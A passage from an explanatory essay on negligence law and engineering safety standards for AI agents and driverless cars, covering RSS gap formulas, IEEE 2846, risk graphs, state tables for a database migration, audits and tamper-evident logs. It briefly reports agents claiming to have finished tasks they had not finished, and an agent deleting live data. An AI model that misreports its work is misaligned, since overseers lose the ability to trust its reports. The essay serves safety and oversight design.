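A judge could use these words to settle a dispute by counting the days and finding out who had authority to change a decision. But they include almost nothing about preventing harm. A company could meet every deadline while running a careless agent, and an explanation 30 days later is little use to a patient who missed an urgent appointment. Only Colorado's attorney general can enforce the law, with fines of up to $20,000 per violation.

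The new law also changes how companies share liability. Under the 2024 Act's joint and several liability, one company could have to pay the whole amount even if others were partly at fault. The new law divides liability by fault, according to Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation*. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) adds that developers and deployers cannot shift responsibility for discrimination claims by contract. Goodwin expects businesses to rely on AI governance frameworks to demonstrate reasonable care, but doing so will protect them less than before because the new law drops the 2024 Act's safe harbour for companies that followed certain recognised frameworks.

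### What breaking or obeying a rule proves

A company that breaks a safety rule can also lose an ordinary negligence claim because of it. In most American states, breaking a safety statute without an excuse counts as negligence in itself ("negligence per se") if the statute aims to prevent the kind of accident that happened and protect the kind of person who was harmed. The claimant then doesn't have to show what a careful company would have done. California instead presumes negligence and lets the defendant rebut the presumption, while some states treat the violation only as evidence of negligence.

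Suppose a statute meant to protect patients from lost medical appointments barred agents from having delete access to a live database unless someone had tested a backup in the previous 24 hours. The software company skips the test, the agent deletes the bookings, and a patient's infection spreads. The patient could rely on the violation to establish carelessness, but would still have to prove that a tested backup would have saved the appointment. If the agent had instead emailed the patient's records to a stranger, the skipped test wouldn't help the patient's case, because backups don't prevent leaks.

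The excavation rule has a similar limit. It protects workers, so a passer-by who fell into an uninspected trench might have to prove negligence in the ordinary way.

An operator may have an excuse if obeying the rule would have been more dangerous than breaking it. In *Tedla v. Ellman* (1939), New York's highest court refused to treat two people as automatically negligent for walking along the wrong side of a highway to avoid much heavier traffic on the side required by statute. The excuse gives a fixed rule some of the flexibility that Cardozo wanted. A car's operator might use it if the law required the car to stop and the only place to stop was flooded.

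Obeying a safety rule is usually weaker evidence of care than breaking one is of negligence. An Illinois statute required trains to sound a bell or whistle starting a quarter of a mile before a crossing. A train traveling at 30 miles an hour would have given Pokora about half a minute's warning. But Cardozo wrote that the railway's duty went beyond these signals if it knew that obstructions near the track made the crossing especially dangerous. In Pokora's case, boxcars obstructed the crossing, so the signals required by the statute might not have been enough.

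An operator can be in the same position as that railway when its setting changes. Suppose the software company tests a backup at six on Friday evening and gives the agent delete access at three on Saturday afternoon. The company has obeyed the invented statute because only 21 hours have passed. But if staff entered new bookings all Saturday morning, the Friday backup wouldn't contain them, and a company that knew this could not reasonably rely on the test. Its compliance would be much better evidence of care if nothing had changed since Friday.

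A legislature can make compliance with a fixed standard a complete defence, and some proposals would protect companies that pass an independent audit. Operators would then know in advance how to avoid liability. But a software company that passed its test on Friday would have no legal reason to run a second backup on Saturday morning, because the test would already protect it from a claim.

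## Writing the standard as conditions and numbers

The excavation rule leaves the hardest judgment to a competent person at the trench. A driverless car may have nobody watching it and half a second to react, so engineers at Mobileye, an Israeli company that develops driving systems, tried to write a driver's duty of care as formulas a car's computer could follow.

### A safe gap as a formula

*On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) introduces Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) as an interpretation of the "duty of care", although in a negligence claim the model would bear on whether that duty was breached. RSS starts from five common-sense rules: don't hit the car in front, don't cut in recklessly, don't insist on your right of way, be careful where you can't see well, and avoid a crash if you can without causing another.

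They wanted formulas partly because test driving cannot practically prove that self-driving cars are safe enough. They estimate that human driving causes about one death per million hours and that the public would expect machines to be a thousand times safer. Demonstrating that would take about 30 billion miles of driving.

For the first rule, the minimum gap between two cars travelling in the same direction is:

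d = v_r·ρ + ½·a·ρ² + (v_r + ρ·a)²/(2·b_min) − v_f²/(2·b_max)

If the result is negative, the minimum gap is zero. The table defines the symbols and gives invented values for two road surfaces.

| Symbol | Meaning | Good surface | Loose or wet surface |
|---|---|---|---|
| v_r | Speed of the car behind | 15 m/s | 15 m/s |
| v_f | Speed of the car in front | 15 m/s | 15 m/s |
| ρ | Response time before the car behind starts to brake | 0.5 s | 0.5 s |
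| a | Hardest acceleration by the car behind during that time | 2 m/s² | 2 m/s² |
| b_min | Weakest braking by the car behind once it responds | 4 m/s² | 2 m/s² |
| b_max | Hardest braking assumed for the car in front | 8 m/s² | 8 m/s² |
| d | Minimum gap | about 26 m | about 58 m |

Both cars are travelling at 54 kilometres an hour (15 m/s). In the worst case, the car behind is still accelerating when the car in front brakes. It travels 7.75 metres and reaches 16 m/s before it starts braking, then needs 32 metres to stop on the good surface. The car in front stops in about 14 metres, so the gap has to be 7.75 + 32 − 14, or about 26 metres. On the loose surface, the car behind needs 64 metres to stop, so the gap has to be about 58 metres.

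The standard slides with the grip of the surface. Halving the grip more than doubles the required gap, and the operator knows the new gap before anyone has an accident. To keep the 26-metre gap on the loose surface, both cars would have to slow to about 33 kilometres an hour.

The second calculation assumes that only the car behind has lost grip. If the car in front could also brake only half as hard, 44 metres would be enough. But two cars on the same road can have very different grip. *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (Koopman, Osyk and Weast, 2019) describes a car braking in a cleared tyre track while the one behind it, slightly to the side, is on ice.

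When the gap to the car in front becomes too small, a car that follows RSS has to start braking at b_min or harder within ρ seconds. It keeps braking until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that such a car never hits the car in front, provided that car doesn't reverse or brake harder than b_max.

The proof applies only to the situations it was written for. Koopman and colleagues, whose research Intel supported, found that the formula compares only where the two cars stop, so it can miss a collision before then. For example, if the car behind always brakes at 8 m/s² and the car in front at no more than 4 m/s², the formula gives a minimum gap of zero because the car behind stops in a shorter distance. But the car in front starts braking first, so the car behind needs a gap of nearly 2 metres. Koopman and colleagues added a second formula for such cases.

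### Who chooses the numbers

Whoever chooses b_max and b_min now makes much of the judgment that a jury would otherwise make. To allow for the car in front stopping dead, the car behind would need a gap of 40 metres on the good surface instead of 26. The longer gap is safer, but other drivers would keep moving into it. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues therefore argue that regulators should set the values, with different ones for wet roads, ice and snow if necessary.

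In January 2022, IEEE (2022), an engineering association that publishes technical standards, could find only two such assumptions in regulation. Germany allowed a driving system to assume that vehicles in front brake at no more than 10 m/s², which would raise the 26-metre gap to about 28.5 metres. A UN rule on automated lane-keeping treated any braking by the system above 5 m/s² as an emergency manoeuvre.

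If no regulator has chosen the values, the developer has to, and a developer that wants its cars to keep up with traffic has a reason to choose values that give short gaps. The choice of model also matters. *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) checked simulated collisions against RSS and two other models of good driving. All three models classed the same 73.8 per cent of the collisions as preventable and the same 2.2 per cent as unpreventable. For the remaining 24 per cent, the answer depended on the model, so lawyers would still argue about which model to use in those cases.

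Mobileye still wants regulators to define "reasonable risk" formally, and complains that traffic law contains vague notions such as driving according to road conditions. But that vague rule is useful, because under it a driver must leave more room on loose gravel even if no regulator has measured the grip of gravel. A car using the formula needs a value for b_min, and if it keeps the value for dry asphalt on gravel, it will follow 32 metres too close and still pass its own safety test.

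RSS is now used mainly as a design method. A Chinese industry alliance approved a standard based on it in 2019, according to Mobileye's *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*. Volkswagen's driverless ID. Buzz van uses a driving policy based on RSS (Mobility Engineering's *MOIA's L4 ID. Buzz AVs Starting Service Next Year*). Mobileye plans to run about 100 robotaxis in an American city from 2027 (CNA's *Self-driving tech supplier Mobileye plans US robotaxi service next year*).

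### What other people might do

IEEE also tried to produce a common formal model of driving decisions. An engineer from Intel, then Mobileye's parent company, led the working group, according to *Safety of autonomous vehicles* (2023). The standard published in 2022, IEEE 2846, only lists the movements of other road users that a driving system must make assumptions about, and leaves the values open. For example, a system following a vehicle must assume some maximum braking by that vehicle. For a pedestrian crossing the road, it must assume a maximum speed and a limit on how sharply the pedestrian can turn.

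The assumptions have to cover "reasonably foreseeable" behaviour, which IEEE defines as "technically possible and with a credible or measurable rate of occurrence". IEEE's review of earlier research shows that this definition allows a wide range of assumptions about pedestrian speed. Studies of people crossing at intersections found average speeds between 1.5 and 1.93 metres a second. The fastest jaywalker in one study reached 4.6, and the review also lists a running speed of 12.4, about as fast as any human has ever run.

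Suppose a road worker is standing 5 metres from the car's path. The worker would reach it in 3.3 seconds at 1.5 metres a second, 1.1 seconds at 4.6 metres a second, and 0.4 seconds at 12.4 metres a second. A sensible company would not plan for the highest speed, which is that of a world-class sprinter. To choose between the other two, it has to decide how rare a movement must be before the car may ignore it.

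That decision should also depend on how much harm the movement could cause. A movement that happens once in 10,000 passes may be unimportant if it scratches a bumper, but not if it kills someone. The Hand formula multiplies likelihood by severity, while IEEE's definition includes only how often something happens. A companion guide from 2024 covers ways of choosing values for different safety targets, so a company could take severity into account when choosing them.

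*Extraction of Road Users' Behavior From Realistic Data* (2023) derives values for four of the standard's scenarios from recorded traffic. This is a good way to set the values for ordinary streets. Unless the recordings include road works, it is less useful for a closed ramp, where a worker may walk backwards into the lane while guiding a lorry.

IEEE's working group says that IEEE 2846 does not cover perception errors or guarantee that the whole system is safe (*WG: VT/ITS/ADS Behavioral Safety*). *Compatibility and future-proof testing for multi-agent systems* (2026) points out that the standard also sets no procedure for checking compliance and doesn't specify how the driverless car itself should behave. A company could therefore follow the standard and still have to show that the values it chose were reasonable.

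The newest international rules do not fix the numbers either. In June 2026 a UN forum approved the first global regulations for fully automated driving (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026). They rely less on strict pass-or-fail tests than on how the manufacturer manages safety, its written case that the system is safe, and monitoring once the cars are on the road (GlobalAutoRegs, *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft*). One of the two regulations, Regulation 185, is still a draft and will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of the countries in the underlying agreement object within six months of 30 July 2026 (United Nations, 2026).

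### Noticing that the conditions have changed

Any set of numbers is valid only under the conditions it was written for, so the UN rules also require manufacturers to describe the operational design domain, meaning the conditions in which the system is designed to operate. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's account of the March draft, lists these conditions as geographic limits, type and condition of road, speed limits, weather, light, and other road users.

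To monitor its domain, a car needs something it can measure or look up for each condition. Cameras can show whether lane markings are visible, a thermometer gives the temperature, and a map or an official list shows which ramps are closed. The car keeps comparing these readings with the limits. For some conditions it has only indirect evidence. A car usually can't measure how well its tyres will grip until it brakes, so Koopman and colleagues suggest that it brake occasionally as a test.

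They also propose dividing the domain into many small regions, each with its own minimum gap. In their example, both cars are travelling at 25 m/s (90 km/h). A gap of about 40 metres is enough when both have good grip, but the car behind needs about 695 metres when it is on ice. A single rule that was safe in all conditions would require 695 metres even on dry roads, and no one would buy a car that followed it. With separate regions, the car can use the short gap when the road is dry and switch when conditions change.

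The car can switch regions before the danger is visible. If the temperature is near freezing and it has rained recently, the car should assume there are patches of ice even if it hasn't detected any. If a ball rolls into the street, the car should slow almost to walking pace in case a child follows. The car can prove that its gap is safe for the region it has selected, but it can only estimate the probability that it has selected the right region.

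When a car leaves its domain altogether, it switches to a defensive mode, which usually means coming to a safe stop. Engineers call the result a minimal risk condition, and a common example is a car parked on the hard shoulder with its hazard lights on. Because stopping can itself be dangerous, the car should prepare for the stop before it reaches the domain's limit. In the motorway case, the car's map shows an open ramp while its cameras show cones. That disagreement alone is a reason to stay on the motorway and take the next exit, even if the car can't tell which is right.

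Returning to normal operation needs a stricter test than staying in it. *Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving* (2023) describes a design with two controllers. The main one drives normally, and a simpler one takes over when the gap falls below the RSS minimum. The main controller gets control back only when the gap is safe by a clear margin. Without that margin, a car whose gap hovered around 26 metres could switch between controllers every second.

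### A risk graph for machines

Designers of factory machines have long used a simpler method called a *risk graph*, a short decision tree in which the answers to three questions about a hazard determine the required level of protection. It needs no formula for each movement. In the international standard ISO 13849-1, the questions are how severe the injury could be, how often or how long people are exposed to the hazard, and whether they could avoid the harm once something went wrong. The levels run from a, the least demanding, to e.

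| Severity and exposure | People could probably avoid the harm | People could hardly avoid it |
|---|---|---|
| Slight injury, rare or brief exposure | a | b |
| Slight injury, frequent or long exposure | b | c |
| Serious injury or death, rare or brief exposure | c | d |
| Serious injury or death, frequent or long exposure | d | e |

The level applies to the part of the machine that protects people, such as a scanner that detects a worker and cuts the power. At level c, this protection must average fewer than 3 dangerous failures per million hours. At level e, it must average fewer than 1 per 10 million hours, which is 30 times stricter.

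Suppose an autonomous excavator could crush someone. On Monday, workers seldom enter its area and have enough open ground to step away, so its protective system needs level c. On Tuesday, a team of electricians starts work beside it, and a new trench behind them blocks their escape. The protective system now needs level e because people are frequently exposed to the hazard and can hardly avoid it.

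Nobody can rebuild the excavator's protective system overnight, but the operator can change the working conditions, and with them the answers to the graph's questions. If the machine works only after the electricians have gone home, exposure is rare again. If someone also fills in or moves the trench, people can get away from the machine, and level c is enough. The graph is therefore useful to an operator even if only the manufacturer can change the machine.

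It is also rough, because each question has only two answers. Two honest assessors might disagree about whether four visits a day are frequent, but their disagreement would be about one visible fact and would change the result by only one level.

With small changes, the three questions work for a database. Severity depends largely on whether anyone could restore the lost data. Exposure is how often the agent can reach live records. Avoidability is whether someone could stop or undo a mistake in time. The deletion at PocketOS took nine seconds, so an operator should assume that nobody could stop a mistake in time.

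### A table for the database move

The following table is an illustration, and no court, regulator or standards body has adopted it. Its precautions are ordinary engineering practice, and many companies already apply them to human engineers. The table adds rules, set in advance, for when each precaution applies.

| | Settled | Changing | Changing with a known fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the state applies | No tables are moving, and the latest automatic check found nothing unusual | From the first table's move until an engineer confirms that the new server is complete | A backup fails, a login error has no explanation, or record counts don't match during the move |
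| Permissions | The agent can read live data and make routine changes, but cannot delete tables | The agent can read both servers and change only a test copy | The agent can read logs and a separate copy, and has no passwords for either live server |
| Approvals | None for routine changes. One engineer approves anything hard to undo | One engineer compares each proposed change with the live tables, then runs it | Two engineers approve each repair, and one of them runs it |
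| Backup tests | Restore a backup once a month | Restore one before the move and after each group of tables, and keep a copy elsewhere | Make and restore a fresh copy before any repair, and leave the older copies untouched |
| Stopping conditions | Pause the agent after an unexpected error | Pause the agent and the move after any login error, missing table or mismatch | Keep the agent off the live servers until an engineer has found the cause and tested the repair |

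The company can apply the graph's logic when it fills in the cells. During the move, mistakes are harder to undo and the tables are easier to confuse, so the agent loses permission to change live data. The figures would vary between companies. In the settled state, a hospital might restore a backup every night, while a hobby website might never restore one.

Software should move the company to a stricter state automatically, but only a named engineer should be able to move it back. The car with two controllers has the same asymmetry. A false alarm costs the company some working time, whereas relaxing the state too early could lose it the bookings.

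On the Saturday of the move, the failed nightly backup would have put the company in the third state before the engineer opened the coding agent. The agent could still have read the logs and suggested deleting the table that seemed unused, but it would have had no password to delete it. Two engineers would have had to look at the live table and one of them make a fresh copy first, so the repair might have taken two hours instead of two minutes.

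### Hazards that nobody listed

Any such list will be incomplete, because the people who write it include only the failures they have seen or can imagine, and a changing environment produces others. Koopman and colleagues mention a lorry that spilled slime eels across a road, a hazard that no design document is likely to list.

Better searching helps to some extent. *Do Not Forget the Obvious* (2026) describes a method in which a language model suggests driving risks that human test planners easily overlook. In a pedestrian-detection experiment, testing the cases ranked as riskiest raised the discovery of critical failures from 34.0 per cent with random selection to 98.5 per cent. The method also requires the final report to state where the evidence is insufficient. But it selects from an existing pool of test cases, so it can't find failures outside that pool.

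A stronger reply is to list permitted conditions instead of hazards. The car doesn't have to recognise slime eels if it can tell that the surface ahead isn't the dry asphalt on its list. The coding agent doesn't need a list of forbidden commands if it can run only six permitted ones. By default, the system then takes more care with anything unlisted.

The table still fails when a hazard involves something nobody thought to measure. At PocketOS, an inventory of the agent's permitted passwords would have missed the forgotten token. The general duty of reasonable care therefore has to apply in addition to the table, so that a company that notices a new hazard has to act on it even if every listed condition looks normal.

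### Triggers that nobody notices

A more serious objection is that the agent may not recognise the situation that calls for care. *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (2025) points out that RSS's formula for a safe gap cannot help if the car fails to detect the vehicle in front. Waymo's cars drove past closure signs in Phoenix without recognising them, so even a perfect rule for responding to a recognised closure would not have stopped them.

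The trigger should therefore come from outside the agent where possible. The program that moves the tables can change the company's state when it moves the first one, whether or not the coding agent has detected a change. A road authority's list can include a closure before a car's cameras detect a cone. The list will sometimes be wrong too, but usually for different reasons.

A second check helps much more if it fails for different reasons than the first. Mobileye uses separate camera and radar-lidar systems, and multiplies together their chances of missing an object to estimate how often both will miss it. If each misses 1 closure in 100 and the misses are independent, both miss 1 in 10,000. But if something also defeats both systems in 1 case in 1,000, such as a lorry knocking the cones and the sign flat, both miss about 1 closure in 900, which is 11 times as many. An official list of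 closures would still include the one with the flattened cones.

A company that doesn't know whether its environment is settled or changing should default to more care. In the invented database example, reviewing a run costs $60 and saves $45 when the database is settled or $1,800 during the move. The review is therefore worth its cost whenever the chance that the database is changing exceeds about 0.9 per cent, and a company that doesn't know the database's state can hardly rule out a chance that small.

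The default works only if someone knows that the state is unknown. An agent that mistakes a half-moved database for a settled one won't ask for more care. The company can deal with this by making "settled" a status that expires. Before each run, a small program could compare the list of tables and the record counts with the previous day's. If it finds a difference or fails to run, the state automatically becomes "changing", which triggers a review before anything is deleted.

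If the program wrongly reported a change before 1 run in 20, needless reviews would add an average of $3 to the cost of each run. A false alarm in a car can do much more harm, since a vehicle that brakes hard for a closure that doesn't exist may cause the crash that braking was meant to prevent. The careful default on a motorway is usually to slow down gradually and keep out of the doubtful lane.

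### Working just below the limit

Companies can also avoid stricter rules by staying just under a fixed threshold. If the stricter rules applied once 5 per cent of the tables had moved, the dental software company could move 4 per cent each weekend and never leave the settled state, even if the first group included the bookings table.

Part of the answer is to choose a trigger low enough that nothing below it is dangerous. The trigger listed above is the first table moved, so the company can't avoid it by splitting the job into small groups. Where the danger grows gradually, a formula often works better than a threshold. Under RSS, raising both cars' speed from 15 to 16 m/s lengthens the minimum gap by a little under 3 metres, with no speed at which the rules suddenly change.

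A car may keep exactly the minimum gap, because that gap is meant to be safe. But the minimum may be too short if an input is wrong. If the car's measurement of the gap could be off by 2 metres, the operator should add 2 metres to the minimum. The operator should also allow for error in the estimate of grip, which can be much larger. A company that has never tested its cars on loose gravel should use a low value for b_min until it has.

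Some companies will still comply only on paper. If the law treats compliance as evidence of care rather than a complete defence, a court can examine why the company moved exactly 4 per cent of its tables every weekend.

### Approvals that become routine

The table relies on people to approve changes, and they may start approving without reading, as with the confirmations in Yao's standard. If a tired engineer catches only 30 per cent of serious errors, a review during the move reduces the $2,000 expected loss by $600 instead of $1,800. The review is still worth its $60 cost, so the company should keep it, but $1,400 of expected loss remains on every run.

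Permissions protect better than approvals, because an agent without a password for the live servers cannot delete a live table even if someone carelessly approves the deletion. In the illustration, routine work in the settled state also needs no approval, which saves money and makes a request during the move unusual enough to attract attention.

The company can also make approval take some work. For example, the engineer could have to open the affected table and enter the date of its newest record instead of just clicking a button. A colleague could occasionally insert a request that should be refused, to check whether anyone refuses it.

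## How an auditor could check that care was taken

A planted request tests only one approval on one day. To find out whether the dental software company took reasonable care all weekend, an auditor (someone who wasn't involved in the work and checks it against evidence) would need to answer three questions.

- Was the standard that the company promised to follow adequate?
- Did its staff follow it?
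- When somebody noticed a new hazard, did the company respond in time?

A good answer to one of these questions doesn't settle the others. A company that promises to test its backups once a year can keep its promise and still be careless. Another might write an excellent table of states and then give every engineer a password that bypasses it. A third might follow its table all weekend but ignore an email about a hazard the table doesn't list.

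To judge whether the standard was adequate, the auditor has to weigh the burden of precautions against the dangers, much as a court would. The auditor can check whether staff followed the standard mostly by looking at records. The response to new hazards matters most in a changing environment, because nobody can list every hazard beforehand. The auditor can assess much of that response by measuring how long it took.

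### From first notice to verified repair

The auditor samples hazard reports and identifies four points in time for each. Accident investigators build similar timelines, but no court or regulator has adopted this audit.

1. *First notice* is when the information reached anyone at the company, or any system that the company was supposed to be watching. If an email arrived at 9:10, the clock starts at 9:10, even if nobody opened a ticket until noon.
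2. *Assessment* is when someone with authority to act wrote down how likely and how serious the harm was.
3. *Restriction* is when a precaution took effect. Asking a colleague to withdraw a password doesn't count until the server stops accepting it.
4. *Verified repair* is when someone tested the repair under the conditions that had caused the trouble.

An invented sample from the software company might look like this.

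| Hazard | First notice | Assessment | Restriction | Verified repair | Agent runs before restriction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two tables with nearly the same name | Saturday 9:10, colleague's email | Saturday 9:40 | Saturday 9:45 | Sunday 16:00 | 1 |
| Failed backup | Saturday 2:00, automatic alert | Saturday 8:30 | Saturday 2:00 | Saturday 11:00 | 0 |
| Password that works on both servers | Tuesday 14:00, engineer's chat message | Thursday 10:00 | Next Monday 9:00 | Next Monday 15:00 | 140 |

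Software paused the agent as soon as the backup failed, before anyone had assessed the fault, which is fine. The password is the serious finding, because the company knew about it for nearly six days and let the agent run 140 times. The number of runs is often more informative than the number of hours, because an agent may do nothing overnight and a great deal in ten minutes. For a fleet of cars, the auditor could count the closed ramps the cars approached.

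The company should set time limits in advance for responding to hazards, based on how dangerous they are, perhaps a few minutes for anything that could destroy live data and a week for a misleading label. A second person should also rate how serious each hazard was, because a company that responded late could otherwise improve its score by calling the hazard minor.

Figures on repair time have to include hazards that are still open. If a company repaired nine hazards in two days each and has left one more open for 90 days, its average repair time for closed hazards is two days. With the open hazard included, the average is at least 10.8 days and rising.

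The auditor should also sample from sources other than the company's hazard register, because support tickets, chat messages, automatic alerts and the developer's warnings will mention hazards that nobody entered. If the auditor finds 40 hazards in those sources and only 30 are in the register, staff are failing to record about a quarter of the hazards they hear about. The sample need not be large. If the company handled one report in ten late, a random sample of 29 reports would have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one late one.

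Waymo's recall reports make some of this possible from public documents, but they cover only the hazards that led to a recall.

A company that stopped its agent after every report would get a perfect score for speed but could cause needless problems for the clinics. The auditor should therefore record what problems each restriction caused and whether the hazard turned out to be real.

### Records that nobody can quietly rewrite

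The audit needs six kinds of record.

| Record | What it should contain | What the auditor can check |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard register | Each report, its source and time, and the reasons for the company's response | How long each step took |
| Environment state | Which server was live, which tables had moved, and when each change happened | Whether stricter rules applied at the time |
| Permissions | Every password and token the agent could use, with the date of each change | Whether a restriction really took effect |
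| Approvals | What the engineer saw, what they decided and how long they took | Whether anyone read the request |
| Agent actions | Commands, the data the agent read, and the results | What the agent did |
| Versions | The model, its instructions and its tools, with the date of each change | Whether earlier tests still apply |

The agent's own explanation cannot replace these records, because it may be wrong. An opinion piece in Observer recommends recording what the customer asked, what data the system retrieved, what it sent and what it did. It adds that when several companies' agents work in a chain, each company may have a log of its own work but no record of what passed between them. The contractor that moves the tables and the company that runs the agent could avoid this gap if both recorded each handover under the same reference number.

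Records also help establish causation. Och (2026), in *Negligence & AI*, writes that model updates can make it hard to identify which system caused an injury, and that version control and audit trails can affect how early a court resolves the issue.

A company controls its own logs, and after an accident it may have a reason to change them. One common protection is a hash chain. A hash is a short fingerprint that a program calculates from text, and changing even one character changes the fingerprint. Each log entry includes the fingerprint of the entry before it. If someone changes "Tuesday 14:00" to "Thursday 9:00", the altered entry no longer matches the fingerprint in the next one.

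Someone who controls the whole log could change an entry and hide the change by recalculating all the later fingerprints. To prevent this, the company can send its latest fingerprint to its auditor or insurer every hour. If anyone then rewrites older entries, the new fingerprints won't match the ones already sent. The fingerprints don't reveal patients' names or anything else in the log.

The agent should have no password that lets it alter its own log. Shapira and colleagues observed that agents sometimes report finishing tasks they haven't finished, so the servers that carry out the agent's commands should write the log entries. Yao would require developers to build tamper-evident logs into their agents, but an operator can set up most of this without the developer's help.

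A hash chain doesn't prove that an entry was true or complete when somebody wrote it. An engineer could hear about a hazard on Tuesday and enter it on Thursday. The auditor can catch some of these delays by comparing the register with timestamps on emails and chat messages.

### What a clean record can prove

Even a log with no failures is limited evidence. Under what statisticians call the rule of three, the 95 per cent upper bound on an agent's failure rate after *n* independent runs without a failure is about 3/*n*. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of *n* clean runs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5 per cent, which is about 3/*n* because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

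After 3,000 clean runs, the bound is therefore 1 in 1,000. But if only 60 of those runs (2 per cent) took place in unstable settings, the bound for those settings is 1 in 20. To lower it to 1 in 1,000, the company would need 3,000 clean runs in unstable settings, or 150,000 runs in all if the proportion stays the same.

The 60 runs may not be independent either. Suppose they all took place during three weekend migrations, and the table layout each weekend would have made either all of that weekend's runs fail or none. The company then has only three independent observations, and the upper bound is about 63 per cent.

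The auditor can learn more from the same records by sampling according to the setting. Suppose approvals were missing from 6 of the 60 unstable runs and from none of the others. A random sample of 100 of the 3,000 runs would have about an 18 per cent chance of including even one of the six. Reading the files for all 60 unstable runs would take less work and would find all six.

Drills can supply evidence missing from normal operation. An engineer can use a copy of the database to cause a login error or move a table halfway through a task, and see whether the agent pauses. If the agent pauses only 90 per cent of the time, 20 independent drills have an 88 per cent chance of exposing at least one failure. Showing that it pauses at least 99 per cent of the time would take about 300 drills without a failure.

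A drill can also test the people. Someone could send in a realistic but false hazard report and time the response. For the driverless cars, the operator could add a fictitious ramp closure to its own map feed and measure how long the cars take to start avoiding that ramp. This would cause a few unnecessary detours. The staff shouldn't know when a drill is coming, or the company will learn only how they perform when they expect one.

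Near misses are more common than accidents, so they give earlier warning. Koopman (2020), in *Safety Performance Indicator (SPI) metrics*, argues that a driverless car with many near misses and traffic violations will probably have a worse incident eventually. But a rising count may only mean that staff have become more willing to report near misses, and if a company punishes people for them, staff will soon report very few. Counting events that software records automatically is safer. For example, if the agent tries to delete a live table and the server refuses, the software can log the near miss without anyone having to decide whether to report it.

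Koopman also recommends counting surprises, meaning conditions the designers didn't know they had to handle. A rising rate can mean the system has become worse at handling the unknown, or that its environment has changed. In either case, the earlier clean runs become weaker evidence.

### Indicators tied to a claim

UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products, uses these counts more precisely. It requires a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular environment. *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues, 2024) explains that the standard also requires safety performance indicators, which the company monitors to check whether the argument still holds.

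*A More Precise Definition for ANSI/UL 4600 Safety Performance Indicators (SPIs)* (Koopman and Kane, 2021) defines a safety performance indicator as a measurement with a threshold, attached to a claim in the safety case. Whether it is acceptable for a camera to miss 1 per cent of objects, for example, depends on the car's other sensors and where the car drives, so the miss rate alone is not enough. If the measurement crosses the threshold, the claim is false and somebody has to revise the safety argument.

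The software company could write indicators like these for its move.

| Claim in the safety case | Measurement | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| The agent cannot delete live tables during the move | Delete commands from the agent that a live server carries out | None |
| Engineers notice unexplained login errors quickly | Share of errors that an engineer opens within 10 minutes | At least 99 per cent |
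| The agent rarely proposes a harmful change | Harmful proposals that reviewers reject | No more than 1 in 1,000 runs |

An auditor who counts only losses can miss problems that a count of rejected proposals would show. Koopman gives the example of a car with two computers, either of which can run it alone. If one crashes every ten minutes, passengers may notice nothing for a day, but if the safety case assumed one crash a year, both computers will probably fail together much sooner than expected. Similarly, an engineer who rejects a harmful deletion every afternoon is preventing losses, but the company is relying on that engineer far more than it planned to.

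An indicator can itself stop working. If the program that counts login errors crashes on Friday, the count for the weekend will be zero. Ratiu and colleagues propose "meta-SPIs", which monitor whether the indicators are performing as expected. A simple version would cause one harmless error a day and check that it appears in the count.

*A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026) observes that the absence of violations should intuitively strengthen confidence in a claim. By the rule of three, how much confidence increases depends on how often the system met conditions that could have produced a violation. A month without deletions only weakly supports the claim about live tables if the agent never tried to delete one.

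According to UL, its UL 4600 standard sets no pass-or-fail criteria and no acceptable level of risk, so the company chooses its own thresholds. *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard* adds that the independent assessor mainly checks whether the safety case is complete and traceable, while experts within the development team do the substantive technical assessment. The assessor's report gives the degree of conformity but not the contents of the safety case. A road worker's lawyer who had only the report could not tell whether the company had tolerated one entry into a closed lane a year or one a week.

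### Judging a decision after the accident

In a trial, the jury already knows that the precautions failed. Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, tested how much this knowledge affects judgments of care. They gave 76 Stanford undergraduates a recorded hearing of about 30 minutes, with slides, on a city that had built a drawbridge. The city could pay an operator $100,000 a year to watch the bridge in winter and raise it if ice and debris threatened to cause a flood. A flood would do about $1 million of damage. All the students received the same rule, a simple form of the Hand formula, under which the operator was a reasonable precaution if the chance of a preventable flood was above 10 per cent a year.

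Some students heard the evidence at a planning meeting, before any flood had happened. The others heard nearly identical evidence at a trial, after a flood in the bridge's first winter had damaged a bakery. The judge also told half of the trial group to beware of hindsight and imagine how events could have turned out differently.

| Group | Students who thought the city should hire, or should have hired, the operator |
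|---|---|
| Before any flood | 6 of 25 (24 per cent) |
| After the flood | 15 of 26 (58 per cent) |
| After the flood, with a warning about hindsight | 14 of 25 (56 per cent) |

Most students who knew about the flood found the city careless for a decision that three-quarters of the other group would have made, and the judge's warning made almost no difference.

The study was small, and the students decided alone, whereas jurors deliberate together. Kamin and Rachlinski also left out the instruction that the claimant has the burden of proof, and accept that this may have exaggerated the effect. A trial may encourage people to look for someone to blame more than a planning meeting does, but real defendants face trials too. Replacing the jury with a judge may not help, since *Negligence Judgments by Judges Biased by Hindsight* reports a similar bias among professional judges in a criminal case.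 *I Knew It All Along* (Conklin, 2022) reports more promising results from an instruction to jurors, so the 1995 instruction may have failed partly because of its wording or presentation.

It can be reasonable to revise an estimate of risk after seeing the outcome. *Hindsight Evidence* argues that courts have not systematically considered what an outcome can show about the earlier risk or the quality of a decision. Suppose someone thinks the annual chance of a flood is equally likely to be 5 or 15 per cent. A flood in the first winter makes the higher figure three times as likely as the lower one and raises the average estimate from 10 to 12.5 per cent, but the city had to decide without knowing about the flood.

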